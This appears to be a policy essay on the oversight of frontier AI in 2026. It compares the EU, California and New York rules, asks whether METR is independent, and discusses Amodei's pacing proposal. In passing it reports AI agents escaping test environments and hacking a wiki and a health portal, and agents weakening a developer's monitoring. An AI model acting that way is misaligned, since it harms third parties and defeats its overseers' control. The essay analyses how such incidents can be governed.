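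Judging whether the order was justified is much harder. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions of this kind from the usual public notice requirements and ordinary court review, so the department did not have to show its evidence. The public evidence about this class of model was mixed. In April Anthropic had restricted a preview of Mythos because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. Fable 5 also had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

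None of this explains what officials learned between 9 and 12 June, or what had changed by 1 July. The episode is good evidence that a willing government with legal power can act fast, but it does little to show that monitoring leads to good decisions, because no outsider can trace the order to a finding. Other developers also learned little about how to avoid the same treatment, and a sanction deters a particular kind of conduct only if companies know what that conduct was.

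An executive order from the same month set out a "voluntary framework", under which the government gets access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. That seems right, since any developer who remembers 12 June will take even a polite request as a threat. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information, so outsiders cannot judge how often officials have objected to a model or why.

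### Legal powers in Europe, California and New York

Other governments have written down more of their rules in advance.

| | Main duties | Maximum fine | Power over the model | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can evaluate it and restrict its sale | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
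| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | None | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None | January 2027 |
| US voluntary framework | None | None | None on paper, but export controls in practice | June 2026 |

California's largest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any of these developers. The European maximum is at least fifteen times as large relative to revenue. For a company that expects to gain billions from a new model, a Californian fine matters mainly because of the press coverage it would bring.

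The definition of an incident may matter more than the fine. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. Breaking into a wiki or a health portal causes neither, so a company could probably leave such a breach unreported without violating that part of the law. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring might qualify, depending on how a court interprets "materially".

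In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. New York's law has not taken effect yet, so it has no track record.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers and may soon use them. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

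The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think this exemption covers these tests. The Hugging Face test involved both an unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the exemption fits the prototype better. If the lawyers are right, the Act applies least to the stage of development in which the known accidents happened.

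Capacity is another constraint. The Commission's AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, and they worked on research funding and industrial policy as well as enforcement. METR gives the office technical assistance, but in its first cases a small team will still face companies that know far more about their own models, and last year's tests may already be too easy for current models.

The European plans could penalize companies for finding and disclosing incidents. The Commission knows about these incidents largely because someone published them, in several cases the company itself. A developer that searched fewer transcripts would have had less to report and might now face no investigation. New York City's hiring law created the same problem for employers with a bad audit. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is the obvious remedy, but it works only if the Commission can catch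 and punish a company that stays silent.

### Who chooses the evaluator?

Gujarat's plants chose and paid their own auditors, who gave them false readings, so it is fair to ask who pays METR. Anthropic did not pay METR for the November assessment, but it did supply free tokens (free use of its models), which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR also lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on its website, and says that these companies have provided access and tokens.

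Refusing fees removes the incentive that corrupted the Indian audits, but other incentives remain, because METR needs access to do its work and each company decides whether to grant it. Anthropic chose METR, could decline individual requests for information, and can choose someone else next time.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is not really independent, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

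The objection about authority is the strongest. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot send them away. METR's record on independence is better than the objection suggests. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it published the differences between the public and private reports. Still, METR agreed every time that the overall risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when it tells a company that a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

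Gujarat's reform suggests that a public body could reduce the conflict by assigning evaluators to developers, paying the evaluators from a common fund and having someone else recheck a sample of their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance to show how far an audit can be trusted, from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive. METR's October review, which relied solely on a document Anthropic had written, would belong near the bottom of such a scale. Requiring developers to state the level would help readers who might otherwise mistake any outside review for a full inspection.

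Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. METR's November assessment took about half a person-year of work, so repeating it every quarter at six companies would need around 13 full-time staff. However, people with the right skills are scarce, and AI companies can pay them more.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed putting more of this into law. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

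The plan would give somebody the power to act on reviews like METR's, which they now lack. METR's assessment took 78 days, so a wait of that length would also give evaluators roughly enough time to finish before work on the next model began.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that leading companies will help write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. Anthropic's earlier conduct gives this worry some support. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, argued that the draft also set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing.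 Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

One argument against the charge of capture is that the most expensive part of the plan would fall on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A rule that applies only to frontier developers would also leave most small firms alone. Whether the charge holds would depend on the details, particularly how the plan defines a "much stronger" model and what evidence the government would need before blocking one. If the bar is as high as in the leaked draft, the government may be unable to use this power in practice. If officials need no public evidence, as with the June order, they could use it against a company they dislike.

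### Can disclosure work without sanctions?

Some of the year's evidence supports oversight without sanctions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. With a few stated exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. They might have been less open if the assessment could have led to a fine.

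Anthropic's August report likewise disclosed that one of its safety filters had a gap for eleven months. Other developers can immediately check their own filters for the same fault, whereas a dispute over a penalty might keep the details secret for years.

Publicity also put pressure on less forthcoming companies. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident after a Reuters story, and by mid-October it had a public list of 19 cases. Investors may add to this pressure now that Anthropic has to describe its risks in securities filings. But they mainly want to know about risks to the share price, which dangers to third parties may not affect.

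The wiki and Medicare cases are the main counterargument. Some employees knew about the wiki for weeks while the company said nothing publicly, and a government did not learn of a breach of its own portal for about three months. The voluntary system worked best when a company had already decided to be open, and METR cannot make an unwilling company take part.

American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty for it, but deliberate violations and crimes are not protected. An AI law could similarly offer leniency to developers that report a breach within days and impose large fines on those that hide one. Companies would then have a reason to search their transcripts thoroughly. Regulators would still need a way to discover what a company had left out, such as protected whistleblowers or evaluators with the right to choose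 which records they read.
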